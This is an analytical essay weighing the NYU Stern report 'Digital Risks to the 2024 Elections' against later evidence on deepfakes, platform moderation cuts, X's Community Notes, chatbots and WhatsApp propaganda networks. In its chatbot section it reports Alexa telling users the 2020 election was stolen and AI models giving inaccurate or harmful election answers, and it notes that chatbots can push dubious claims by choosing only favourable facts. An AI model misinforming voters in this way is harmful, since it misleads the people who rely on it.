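# "Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections": the NYU Stern report and what happened

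## What did the report argue, and on what evidence?

In February 2024, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights published *Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections* (Barrett, Hendrix and Richard-Carvajal, 2024), a report on how digital technology might disrupt that year's voting. It dealt mainly with the United States, which would elect a president that November, and included short passages on South Korea, India, Mexico and the European Union. Paul Barrett was the Center's deputy director, and Cecely Richard-Carvajal was a fellow there. Justin Hendrix did research at NYU's engineering school and ran Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit outlet on technology and democracy. The Center, founded in 2013, describes itself as the first human rights center at a business school. Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Open Society Foundations supported its work on technology and democracy.

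About two billion people in more than 50 countries were due to vote in 2024. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and public attention had turned to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video from a written prompt. Much of the worry about elections concerned deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered media showing a person doing or saying something they did not. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world and warned that AI was amplifying distorted information, a warning cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. Misinformation is any false information, whatever the intent, and disinformation is false information spread to deceive.

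### Creation and distribution

Barrett and his co-authors thought this attention was misplaced, or at least out of proportion. They argued that the leading technology-related threat was less the creation of content with AI than "the distribution of false, hateful, and violent content via social media platforms." Creation means making the item, such as a cloned voice or an invented news story. Distribution means getting it to an audience, which involves the users who share it, the algorithms that recommend it, and the staff who decide whether it stays up. A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI, such as real footage that someone has slowed, cut or mislabeled. It spreads the same way as a deepfake.

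The two threats, AI-made falsehoods and the platforms' retreat from safeguards, overlap because a deepfake does no harm unless someone distributes it. The report offered no common scale for weighing them, but later evidence can still bear on its ranking. If AI-made material accounted for most of the year's influential falsehoods, the report would have underrated creation. If platforms cut their safeguards and falsehoods spread no further than before, it would have overrated the platforms' retreat as a cause.

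The headline version of the claim leaves out some qualifications. "Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections" ranks only technology-related threats, and its conclusion holds political leaders, partisan cable television, podcasters and millions of voters responsible for the state of politics. It also predicts that AI will make political disinformation easier to produce and more believable.

### Seven risks and the links between them

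Barrett and colleagues list seven risks to US elections, the first being that social media platforms have retreated from policing harmful content. After Russian operatives used social media to meddle in the 2016 election, the large companies expanded their trust and safety departments, which set and enforce rules on harmful content, and included teams for election integrity. Then advertising revenue fell, and layoffs in 2022 and 2023 shrank those teams, most severely at X (formerly Twitter) under Elon Musk. Companies also loosened their content moderation, the decisions to remove, label, demote or leave up what users post. Meta agreed to run political ads questioning the 2020 result, and YouTube stopped removing videos that falsely alleged fraud in that election. Consistent with this, the advocacy group Free Press counted 17 policies against hate and misinformation that X, Meta and YouTube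 had together dropped, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023).

"Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections" attributes the companies' retreat from election work mainly to money, but also to politics. Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, told the authors that companies had "no air cover" for this work and felt only pressure to cut it.

Generative AI comes second in "Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections". The report warned that it could fool voters with particular fakes and also weaken trust in political information generally. Part of that loss of trust is the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Trump had already tried this, blaming AI for an attack ad made from real footage of his verbal stumbles, as News Literacy Matters' *Q* recounts. The report also included doubters such as the political scientist Brendan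 Nyhan, who had said in 2023 that there was no convincing case of a deepfake making a difference in politics. It responded that the technology was improving and that a US presidential election would give people a stronger motive to use it, a forecast nobody could check at the time.

One passage in the report links AI directly to distribution. In Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics*, researchers at NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics had suggested that fabricated videos might reach people on TikTok whom they would not reach elsewhere, because TikTok recommends clips from outside a user's network. TikTok called this "entirely speculative," and the researchers had raised it only as a possibility.

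"Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections" lists Donald Trump's rhetoric as the third risk and treats it as the main source of the next three. More than 150 menacing posts appeared on Truth Social, his own platform, within a day of the Colorado Supreme Court's ruling in December 2023 that he was ineligible for the presidency. The fourth risk is the spread of such threats to the people who run elections. Jena Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state, told the authors she had received 64 death threats in three months. In a 2023 survey by the Brennan Center for Justice, one in three local election officials reported being harassed or threatened because of their work. The report describes a loop in which experienced officials quit, their replacements make more mistakes, and each mistake feeds another story about a stolen election.

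The fifth risk in the report is voter suppression, mainly through mass challenges to voter registrations. Before two Senate runoffs in Georgia in January 2021, the Texas group True the Vote and its Republican allies challenged the eligibility of about 360,000 voters. In the end, officials rejected a few dozen ballots. The report also describes a social media campaign against ERIC, a shared database that helps states keep their voter rolls accurate, and notes that at least nine Republican-led states had left it.

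The sixth risk is the campaign against people who study misinformation. A House subcommittee led by the Republican Jim Jordan had demanded researchers' emails, two Republican attorneys general had sued the Biden administration over its contacts with platforms, and X had sued two of its critics. Alex Stamos, the former head of the Stanford Internet Observatory, said in remarks quoted by Just Security that Stanford's legal fees were approaching seven figures and that this discouraged his group from studying the 2024 election at all. The campaign also worsened the first risk, since companies wanted to avoid Republican anger as well as save money. It affected the seventh risk too, which is interference by China, Russia and Iran. All three run influence operations, which are organized and usually covert efforts to sway a public. Meta reported in November 2023 that the federal government had stopped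 sharing threat information with it in July.

"Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections" ranks one risk first but does not rank the other six against one another. It does say that domestic falsehood had become a bigger problem than foreign interference.

### What the evidence can support

Much of the report is based on interviews with current and former platform employees (including an unnamed senior executive still at X), academics, the head of Microsoft's threat analysis center, and election officials in Colorado, Ohio and Arizona. Its 108 endnotes cite news stories heavily, along with company statements, government documents, advocacy groups' reports and some academic papers.

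The report's only new quantitative data come from a survey of 1,104 likely US voters that the polling firm Dynata ran for the Center in December 2023. Democrats and Republicans, including those who leaned toward each party, each made up 41% of the sample. Of those surveyed, 33.8% said they got most of their news about politics and elections from social media, compared with 21.1% from cable television and 6% from newspapers. To check news they had seen on social media, 76.8% used search engines, 32.2% used fact-checking organizations and 10.5% used generative AI apps. For both social and traditional media, almost nine in ten felt at least somewhat confident that they could spot false news, and more than two thirds said that type of media increased political divisiveness.

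The one-third figure for social media depends on the question asked. Rutgers University, in a survey project with Northeastern and other universities, found that only 9% of respondents called social media their most important source of election news. A person may see most of their news in a feed without valuing it most, and the samples also differed. High confidence scores are self-ratings, so they don't show whether people can tell true from false.

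This evidence is fairly strong for claims about staffing and policy, since company announcements and the accounts of former insiders can establish that a team shrank or a rule changed. But former insiders may have reasons to think the lost teams were effective, and the report includes company replies in several places. Harassment of officials is also well documented. The report could not show that any of this would change votes. It did not measure how many people saw false content, or compare the reach of AI-made falsehoods with that of other falsehoods.

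Other research gives some reason to doubt that online misinformation has large effects on the average voter. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues used national survey and behavioral data from around the 2020 and 2022 elections and found that few people had heavily skewed online information diets, and that even Trump supporters changed their views on fraud claims after seeing fact-checks. Zeve Sanderson of NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics told Dazed that misinformation makes up a small share of what the average person consumes. These findings matter less for the threats against election workers, because a few hundred angry people are enough to drive an official out of a job.

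### Elections outside the United States

The foreign snapshots run to about three pages and draw largely on journalists and local experts. In South Korea, which was to elect its legislature in April, the first risk the report describes is the government. President Yoon Suk Yeol and his supporters were calling critical coverage "fake news" and pursuing outlets with lawsuits and criminal investigations. Korean researchers had also found that more than 50 false accounts had posted some 30,000 comments on the web portal Naver, and they suspected that the accounts were linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

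"Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections" covers India at the greatest length. The ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had about 150,000 workers promoting its message, mainly on WhatsApp, where they mixed praise for the party with false stories about Muslims. The BJP government was also pressing platforms to take down its critics' posts. For Mexico, the report cites falsehoods from President Andrés Manuel López Obrador and his party, and platforms' weaker moderation in Spanish. For the European Union, it predicts that Russia will work against aid to Ukraine and loyalty to NATO, and it describes Doppelgänger, a Russia-based operation that published fake articles on clones of real news sites such as Bild and The Guardian.

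These cases broadly support the report's emphasis on distribution, though India and South Korea complicate it. When a government spreads falsehoods or uses the fight against them to punish critics, stricter content removal can help that government.

The passage on India also misidentifies a party. Barrett and colleagues write that the "incumbent BJP" in the state of Telangana complained about Congress party deepfakes of "BJP president K Chandrashekar Rao." Rao led a rival party, the Bharat Rashtra Samithi (BRS), which then governed the state, and the report's endnote 89 links to a Times of India story about a complaint by the BRS. The case is still an example of an alleged election deepfake.

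### Reception and the question of partisanship

Early coverage mostly repeated the report's thesis. *Social Media Bigger Threat To Elections In 2024 Than AI* (Chowdhury, 2024), published by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, called the report "US-centric" and presented generative AI as its second biggest threat, a ranking that does not appear in the report. BOOM was not fully independent of the report, since its deputy editor was interviewed for it. *【紐約大學研究】美國大選資訊戰的頭號風險* (李, 2024), a Chinese-language summary for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, stressed that the main dangers were domestic. Later in the year, *So Far, the Biggest Threat to Election Integrity in 2024 Isn't Deepfakes* (2024), from the advocacy group Public Knowledge, took much the same position, and the Integrity Institute's *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* describes AI as an "accelerant" on fires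 already burning.

Two of the authors restated their case in March. Barrett and Hendrix (2024), in *AI Isn't Our Election Safety Problem, Disinformation Is*, writing for TIME (2024), were gentler on AI fears than that title suggests. They opened with AI, adding a robocall that had imitated Joe Biden's voice in January and that the report leaves out, and only then said that "AI is far from the whole story." Social media, they wrote, made the threat of AI disinformation more daunting. On this version the two dangers multiply each other, which is easier to defend than a strict ranking and harder to test. They ended by urging platforms to slow viral posts and rebuild their moderation teams, a short selection from the ten recommendations in the report. (Another of the ten concerns content provenance, data attached to a file that records how it was made and edited, as in the C2PA standard.)

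An obvious objection is that the report is partisan. Four of its seven risks concern Trump, Republicans or conservative activists, and some of its language is emotional, including references to Trump's "baleful influence" and a "digital fever swamp." The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says it has "an advocacy agenda," and its director, Michael Posner, served in the Obama administration. Hendrix may also have had a stake in the sixth risk, because congressional Republicans had reportedly sought information from the engineering school where he taught. The report discloses this in an endnote.

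"Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections" justifies the imbalance by saying that, although extreme voices exist on the left, the viciousness from the right is "asymmetric in its extent and potential for harm." It cites the attempt to overturn the 2020 election and the attack on the Capitol, which had no counterpart on the left in that election. But showing that online abuse in general is asymmetric would require a comparison, and the report does not count threats from each side. It does mention that some Trump allies, including Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, had been victims of false emergency calls that sent armed police to their homes.

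The charge is strongest against the section on voter suppression, where the authors attribute a motive. Cleta Mitchell, a Republican lawyer who leads a network of activists on election rules, told them that neither she nor her colleagues had ever tried to suppress the vote, and that they opposed only illegal votes. John Richards, who developed EagleAI, a tool for examining voter registrations, said it was nonpartisan and meant to prevent disenfranchisement. The Georgia figures show that a mass challenge turned up very few invalid ballots, but not what the challengers intended. The ranking of distribution above AI, by contrast, does not depend on which party spreads more falsehoods.

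## How much did AI-generated deception matter in 2024?

Barrett and colleagues ranked AI below social media as a risk, but they still expected fakes to become cheaper and more convincing, trust to decline and more people to use the liar's dividend. They already had examples of AI-made deception. In June 2023, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign circulated fake images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the former health official whom many Trump supporters revile. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, had identified 49 websites hosting false AI-made articles in May 2023 and more than 600 that December.

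Experts disagreed about how much AI-generated deception would matter. Brendan Nyhan's view was that no deepfake had yet made a difference in politics. The report quotes Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, as saying that skeptics were "looking at where we are today, not where we are going." Farid cited a wave of viral fake images from the conflict in the Middle East, which had no parallel in the Ukraine war two years earlier, and research in which people often couldn't tell AI-made faces from real ones. Because this evidence concerned the quality and number of fakes rather than their political effects, Farid could be right about the technology and Nyhan still right about elections. The 2024 evidence mostly suggests that both were right, though it has large gaps.

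### The Slovak audio

The report called Slovakia's September 2023 election a "preview" of what other countries might face. Two days before the vote, an audio clip appeared on Facebook in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to be plotting with a journalist to buy votes. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers at Agence France-Presse found signs of AI manipulation. But the clip came out during a pre-election silence period, which limited what Slovak media could say about it, and Facebook's rules on manipulated media covered video but not audio. Robert Fico's party, Smer, won the election, and his government cut off military aid to Ukraine.

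Tens of thousands of people heard the clip, according to *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023). It spread through social networks and chain emails, and commentators soon wondered whether it was the first deepfake to swing an election.

De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, call that idea reductive. One argument for it was that Šimečka led in the exit polls and then lost. They answer that Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and often refused to talk to them, so the polls understated his vote. Another problem with this argument is that exit pollsters question people who have already voted, so any votes the clip changed would have affected the exit polls too. De Nadal and Jančárik add that the clip matched what many Slovaks already believed. Only 18% trusted their government before the election, and more than half accepted false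 stories about election manipulation.

Haughton, Cutts and Rybář (2025), in *A Narrow Path to Victory*, use a survey from the days after the vote and attribute Fico's win to his message of strong leadership and his policy offers to particular groups of voters. They also note that he could return to power only by forming a coalition. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues instead that the clip played a key role in bringing out disenchanted voters, but it dates from early 2024 and describes its own analysis as speculative because so little data was available. None of these works measures how many votes the clip changed. The survey gives good reasons for Fico's win that don't involve the clip, but it can't rule out a small effect.

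De Nadal and Jančárik do not treat the clip as harmless. Some prominent politicians shared it, and it seems to have circulated widely on pro-Fico Telegram channels, where outsiders can't easily estimate the audience. Still, Fico's own campaign video calling Ukrainian soldiers "pure fascists" drew tens of thousands of interactions and coverage in major outlets.

### The Biden robocall

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice. "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," the voice told them, as quoted in *Combatting deepfakes* (2024). The Federal Communications Commission fined the perpetrator $6 million.

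The report's omission of the call matters because the call doesn't fit the report's ranking well. Someone used AI to try to keep people from voting, and the call reached them by phone, so no social media moderator could have stopped it. But the call probably didn't need AI. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, note in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that it was a static recording, which a human impersonator could have made about as easily. They also doubt that it had much effect, since it could work only on people who believed that the president was phoning them personally to ask them not to vote.

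### Seventy-eight cases

Kapoor and Narayanan applied the same reasoning to every case in the AI Elections Project, WIRED magazine's database of 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. They first judged whether the person using AI meant to deceive. If so, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor.

In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. Venezuelan journalists used AI avatars to present the news to avoid government retaliation. A California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used an AI copy of it to speak to voters. Of the 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed meant to improve the material rather than mislead. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams using politicians' likenesses. Excluding those, 39 of 74 cases were non-deceptive.

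Making the deceptive content in each case without AI would have cost an estimated few hundred dollars at most. Some fakes combined real and AI-generated material. Trump shared a set of images implying that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him, and two were real pictures of a Trump supporter who liked Swift. Other people got similar results without AI. Someone slowed down a recording of Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict victory for his opponent, Narendra Modi.

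I would not read "half weren't deceptive" as "half were harmless."

The category includes chatbots that gave voters wrong answers about the election. The cost estimates are also per item. A national campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but that price would deter a hobbyist who wanted fifty versions by the evening. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) largely agree with Kapoor and Narayanan but concede that propagandists may abandon crude fakes once a convincing deepfake takes minutes instead of days. That would change which kinds of fakes circulate, but not necessarily how many people they fool.

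### What the counts count

A much larger tally seems more worrying. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organization based in Switzerland, examined all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. Its report, *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), lists 215 incidents involving generative AI, with at least one in 80% of those countries. It classes AI's role as harmful in 69% of the incidents.

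That 69% does not contradict Kapoor and Narayanan's half, because the two figures measure different things. Kapoor and Narayanan judged intent for themselves. IPIE (2025) built its database from media reports, and in its press release it described the 69% as "portrayed as having a harmful role." Reporters are probably more likely to write about an AI fake that alarms people than about a translated speech. The 80% figure is also easy to misread, because it includes every country with at least one incident, however few people noticed it.

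Neither tally can show how much of the year's election misinformation came from AI, since both leave out falsehoods made without it. The German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images*, which tracks "significant" cases from September 2023 onward, has the same limitation. Other researchers did include falsehoods made without AI, and Kapoor and Narayanan collect several of their results, as do Simon and Altay.

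| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IPIE | Reported AI incidents in 50 countries | 215 |
| German Marshall Fund | Significant AI cases worldwide | 133 |
| Alan Turing Institute | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election | 16 |
| News Literacy Project | Known misinformation about the US election | Seven cheap fakes for each AI item |
| Garimella and Chauchard | Viral WhatsApp messages in India | Under two dozen of 1,858 had AI content |
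| Fact-checkers in Bangladesh | Items they had checked | 1.9% were deepfakes |

The last three results all make AI's role look minor, but they measure different things. The American ratio compares AI items only with cheap fakes. The Indian figure, about 1%, is AI's share of all viral messages in the sample, including true ones. The Bangladeshi figure depends on what fact-checkers chose to examine.

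All these counts can miss fakes that nobody detected. DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, had this problem when it studied AI in six countries' elections, because campaigns often have no incentive to reveal that they used it. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) draws on two trackers and limits its claims to uses that "came to public attention." AI-written text is probably the biggest gap, since a false post from a chatbot looks like any other false post. The Indian researchers partly avoided the problem by starting from messages rather than news stories, but they still had to recognize AI content. Counts can also include content that AI didn't generate. Kapoor and Narayanan found that WIRED's database had listed a video of a hired actor as AI-generated.

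The more serious weakness in using these numbers to judge the report's ranking is that they are mostly counts of items, not viewers. A clip heard by a million people matters more than a hundred clips that nobody opens. A proper test would compare how many people saw AI-made falsehoods with how many saw other kinds, and measure how each affected their beliefs or votes.

### Attention and demand

Simon and Altay give reasons to expect a small effect even without such a test. They argue that a flood of AI content can damage an election only if people use AI more for falsehood than for truth, the falsehoods reach an audience, and the audience finds them persuasive. They grant the first condition for the sake of argument and see the second as the main bottleneck. One more fake is "another drop in the ocean" because voters have limited attention and already receive more messages during an election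 than they can take in.

The third step is hard too. One analysis they cite pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections, and the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. In another study, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal impact.

The other half of Simon and Altay's argument is about demand. False and inflammatory content mostly reaches a small group of people who look for it, and the internet already holds more of it than they can use. These people want a story that fits their views, and a crude fake can give them one. Realism also matters less than the source. Simon and Altay suggest that a poor phone video shared by the BBC would have far more impact than a polished one from an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked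 it.

This reasoning only partly supports the report's ranking. If limited attention is what keeps misinformation from reaching people, distribution matters more than creation, and Kapoor and Narayanan likewise note that AI makes misinformation easier to produce but not easier to spread. But if people consume falsehoods because they want them, the platforms' retreat from moderation should also matter less, since motivated people will find falsehoods anyway. Someone who accepts the whole argument would have to rank both of the report's first two risks lower.

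The argument's proponents acknowledge that it has limits. Simon and Altay confine it to broadly democratic countries, and Kapoor and Narayanan think theirs fits best where a race is close and polarized and the parties have similar means of reaching voters. De Nadal and Jančárik object that low average consumption can be misleading, because a small group can have a disproportionate influence on politics, as followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory did in the United States. They also doubt that findings from countries with trusted news media apply to Slovakia, where trust is very low.

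### Harms beyond the vote count

Deepfakes could do damage without changing how anyone votes. The report feared they would reduce trust, and a small German experiment that Simon and Altay discuss found some evidence of this. People who saw a deepfake then rated all types of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them it was fake. But each participant saw only one short clip, and the researchers did not check whether the suspicion lasted. Simon and Altay think people may respond by relying more on sources they already trust. They find little evidence that AI has caused widespread doubt about all information, but trust depends on so many other things that a modest effect would be hard to detect.

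They accept that the liar's dividend is real. Limited evidence suggests that a politician can benefit from calling a genuine recording fake, but no systematic research shows that this defense has reshaped a major political story. They argue that partisans tend to believe their own side's denials whatever the excuse. Incident counts are a poor guide to this tactic because dismissing a real video creates no AI content to count. In the Slovak case, politicians did the reverse by spreading a fake and treating it as genuine.

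The skeptics' case is weaker for local races. Simon and Altay concede that AI content could have a stronger effect where few other messages circulate, and many local contests get little news coverage. There is almost no evidence about these races from 2024. IPIE covered national elections, and a faked recording of a school board candidate is unlikely to be reported internationally.

Fakes can also hurt the people they depict. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, studied the 2024 elections in Brazil and Mexico and found that AI was amplifying gender-based political violence, which disproportionately targeted women and LGBTQIA+ candidates. Such abuse could drive people out of politics even if it persuades no voters, much as threats drive out election officials.

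### Better fakes and chatbots

Farid's point about the direction of the technology still applied after the 2024 elections. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) examines synthetic images from the following year. They appeared on several platforms, but most reached small audiences and came from accounts with little visibility. On X, the users who posted the most deepfakes generally had few followers, and widely followed accounts did not share many. The study concludes that deepfakes did not substantially shape online attention.

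It also contains a result that favors Farid. Highly realistic fabricated images were fairly rare, but they drew more engagement than most of the political categories. This is some evidence against the claim that quality hardly matters, but it doesn't refute the claim, since people may share an image because it is striking or funny, and engagement figures don't measure whether they believed it. If realism does attract attention, though, better models could ease the bottleneck that Simon and Altay's argument relies on.

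A chatbot both writes a message and delivers it, so it doesn't fit neatly into the report's division between creation and distribution. Barrett and colleagues mentioned that Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, had reportedly told users the 2020 election was stolen, a fault Amazon said it had fixed, but they treated it as one more source of distrust.

Relatively few people were getting news from generative AI at the time. In a 2024 survey of six countries that Simon and Altay cite, 24% of respondents had used it to get information and 5% had used it for the latest news. In a larger international survey in 2025, the figure for news was 7%. In February 2024, the news outlet Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study at Princeton put election questions to five AI models and found the replies "often inaccurate, misleading, and even downright harmful." A study of the UK general election that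 year had somewhat better results. Simon and Altay reply that friends and relatives get things wrong too, but they accept that a chatbot could do harm if people used it in place of better sources.

Chatbots differ most from deepfakes in how they persuade, since they can argue with a person. In experiments, conversations with chatbots have reduced belief in conspiracy theories and prejudice against undocumented immigrants. Early evidence suggests that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying facts and answering a person's particular objections. This may make them less effective at promoting false claims, although they can also support a dubious claim by selecting only the true facts that favor it. Tailoring messages to individual readers adds less than many people feared. When Hackenburg and Margetts tested political messages written by GPT-4, those aimed at a reader's personal traits persuaded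 no better than general ones.

These experiments paid people to take part, whereas a campaign would have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. For that reason, Chen and colleagues judged in 2025 that traditional campaign methods were still much easier to scale. Political parties could avoid this problem by reaching voters through a chatbot they already use, but as of July 2025 Simon and Altay knew of no AI company that had announced plans to allow this.

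## Did weaker platforms and foreign operations do the expected damage?

Barrett and colleagues based their top-ranked risk largely on staffing. By spring 2023, Elon Musk had fired about 6,000 people at X, 80% of its employees, and that September he said of the elections unit, "Yeah, they're gone." Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had more than 300 people on its elections team around the 2020 vote, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, regularly met the team's leaders. By the November 2022 midterms, the team had 60 people and the meetings had stopped.

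Yoel Roth, who was advising other platforms as a consultant, said they used X's decline to justify doing less. In his account, they followed X partly because Musk had cut so deeply that smaller cuts elsewhere looked moderate. In August 2023, Trump used Meta's looser rules on political ads to run a Facebook ad that called the 2020 election rigged. Meta also continued to exempt politicians from its fact-checking program.

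Meta replied that many employees without "elections" in their job titles worked on elections, and that top managers received regular updates. YouTube still denied advertising revenue to videos alleging fraud in the 2020 election. A senior executive at X admitted that the company did not want to judge election claims. The executive thought X policed harmful content well enough through Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections that can appear under misleading posts.

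Looking at what the platforms let through is more useful than counting their staff, because a company can lose staff and still catch more falsehoods if its software improves.

### What got through in 2024

The report cited one such test. In October 2022, the advocacy group Global Witness and a research team at NYU's engineering school submitted 20 ads with false information about the midterms to TikTok, Facebook and YouTube, then deleted them before the public could see them. Global Witness published the results in *Facebook and TikTok fail to block deceptive ads*. It repeated the test two years later with eight ads, as Ortutay (2024) reports in *Watchdog says TikTok approved ads with election misinformation*.

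| Platform | False ads approved in 2022 | False ads approved in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 18 of 20 (90%) | 4 of 8 |
| Facebook | 7 of 20 (35%) | 1 of 8 |
| YouTube | None | 4 of 8, but it published none |

Global Witness concluded that the companies, especially Facebook, had improved. YouTube asked the testers for more identification before it would run the four ads, so nobody knows whether it would have run them if the testers had complied. TikTok, which bans all political ads, said its four had passed only the first stage of moderation. Meta called the test "extremely limited in scope."

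Meta had a point about the sample size. If Facebook still approved 35% of such ads, a test of eight ads would result in at most one approval about one time in six. But the 2024 ads replaced letters with numbers and symbols to get past automated filters, which should have made them harder to catch. The improvement may well be real, and it doesn't fit the view that platforms were getting steadily worse.

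But Meta had already shrunk its elections team around the time of the 2022 test, so the two results can't show how Facebook's performance compared with 2020. The results also don't cover X. Companies nearly always police ads more strictly than ordinary posts, which were the report's main concern. Performance may also vary by country. In Global Witness' *TikTok and YouTube pass new test* (2024), both platforms rejected the prohibited ads the group submitted before the UK general election, although they had failed similar tests elsewhere.

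The evidence about X is less favorable. Community Notes contributors rate proposed notes, and X shows a note to the public only if contributors who have usually disagreed with each other find it helpful. This rule makes it harder for one political side to take over the system, but notes are least likely to get the required agreement on the subjects that divide people most, including elections.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Rated Not Helpful* (2024) examined 283 misleading posts about US elections for which contributors had proposed notes between January and late August 2024. Of these, 209 (74%) had an accurate note that X was not showing to the public. Those 209 posts drew 2.2 billion views. X displayed notes on 20 posts, but often late, and the posts got 13 times as many views as the notes.

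X had sued this group in 2023, and the group's researchers decided for themselves which posts were misleading and which notes were accurate. They also left out posts whose notes had 150 ratings or fewer, so the sample leans toward popular and disputed material. Poynter (2024), a journalism institute, found a higher success rate among heavily rated notes from Election Day, after X had changed the system to display notes faster. Of 55 posts that made checkable claims about the election, 29% carried a note rated helpful. Poynter still judged the program's effect on election information "marginal at best."

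A spokesperson for X said notes help people identify misleading content better than traditional warning flags do, according to Cyprus Mail's *Musk and X are epicenter of US election misinformation, experts say* (2024). That could be true even if Poynter is right, since notes can help the people who see them but reach very few.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's figures also help compare AI with distribution, because they include views and most tallies of AI incidents do not. One post in the sample, which promoted a video with an AI-generated imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, had 135 million views, about 6% of the total for the 209 posts. Posts claiming that Democrats were importing illegal voters had 1.1 billion views. The researchers did not sort the posts by whether they used AI, so AI's share could be higher than 6%, but the claim about importing voters can be made without a fabricated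 video. The figures support the report's ranking of distribution above AI, at least on this platform.

Musk was among the most prominent sources of false claims on X. Fact-checkers rated at least 87 of his 2024 posts about the election false or misleading, and these drew 2 billion views. After he endorsed Trump in July, his political posts drew 17.1 billion views, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Musk's Political Posts* (2024), more than twice as many as all the US political campaign ads that X disclosed for the same period. PolitiFact's *2 weeks, 450 posts* found that he promoted misleading or inaccurate content on most days of the two weeks it reviewed.

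The report warned about a platform that stopped enforcing its rules. It contained much less about an owner using the platform to campaign, as Musk did. Rehiring moderators would not obviously solve that problem, since they would work for him.

### Did the exposure change beliefs or votes?

None of these counts measured what people believed afterward or how they voted. A total in the billions also means little unless we know how much else people saw, a central argument of *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024). Nyhan is the political scientist the report quoted as a doubter about deepfakes. The paper notes that the 20 most viewed Facebook posts in the United States in early 2023 had 776.3 million views but made up only 0.04% of what Americans viewed on the platform.

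Exposure is also very uneven. Around the 2016 election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposure to links from dubious websites, and 1% accounted for 70% of exposure to Russian influence accounts. Budak and colleagues, like Simon and Altay, conclude that exposure is concentrated among a motivated fringe.

They also describe experiments that academics ran with Meta around the 2020 election. In one, some consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw their feeds in reverse chronological order for three months instead of ranked by Meta's algorithm. They saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but the researchers detected no change in a range of political attitudes. In another, showing people less content from sources that shared their politics did not affect their hostility toward the other side.

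These results are evidence against ranking platforms as the leading threat. If three months of a different feed did not change people's attitudes, a weaker moderation team may not change them much either. But the experiments took place while Meta still had its large elections team and its 2020 rules. They changed what individual users saw, and did not test the effect of dismantling much of that system. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that social media may have caused more serious problems before Facebook and YouTube responded to criticism in the late 2010s. Much of their other evidence also predates Musk's purchase of Twitter.

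The same researchers still want platforms to be held accountable for what the heaviest consumers of extreme content see, because they think the risk of real-world harm is greatest among those users. Their concern is similar to the report's concern about threats to election workers.

Removing content or accounts may reduce fringe content less than the report suggested. The report cited 2021 research in which bans from major platforms limited the reach of extreme speech. But Budak and colleagues point to Parler, a far-right site that went offline after the attack on the Capitol. Its users turned to similar sites, and overall consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall. The researchers also stress that politicians and television often spread falsehoods to far larger audiences than the internet does. Someone who accepts that would probably rank Trump's rhetoric, third on the report's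 list, above the platforms.

Some researchers disagree. Scientific American describes a "vigorous debate" among academics and mentions another commentary in Nature that calls misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people think.

### Messaging apps

Most of this research covers public platforms in the United States and Western Europe. Elsewhere, much political messaging goes through WhatsApp, Telegram or Viber. In October 2024, the NYU Stern Center published *Covert Campaigns* (Olaizola Rosenblat, Trauthig and Woolley, 2024), a study of these apps based on interviews with political operatives in 17 countries and a survey of more than 4,500 users in nine. Many private chats are end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender and recipients can read the messages. The company therefore can't check what people are sharing, and researchers can't easily count it.

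The operatives said they start long before a campaign, spending months or years building networks of chat groups, either by joining existing ones or by collecting phone numbers, sometimes door to door. They then post in a channel, which broadcasts one way to an unlimited audience, and forward the post to the groups. Each forwarded copy carries a link back to the channel, which brings in new followers. In Mexico, propagandists set up a fake channel for the news site Animal Político and got WhatsApp to verify it. They used its success to sell their services to local politicians until the channel disappeared, probably because someone reported it.

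Channels are not encrypted, so a company can moderate them, but it may act too late. When official channels of India's BJP shared anti-Muslim videos before the 2024 vote, WhatsApp took the videos down within hours. By then copies were circulating in encrypted groups, where WhatsApp couldn't see them.

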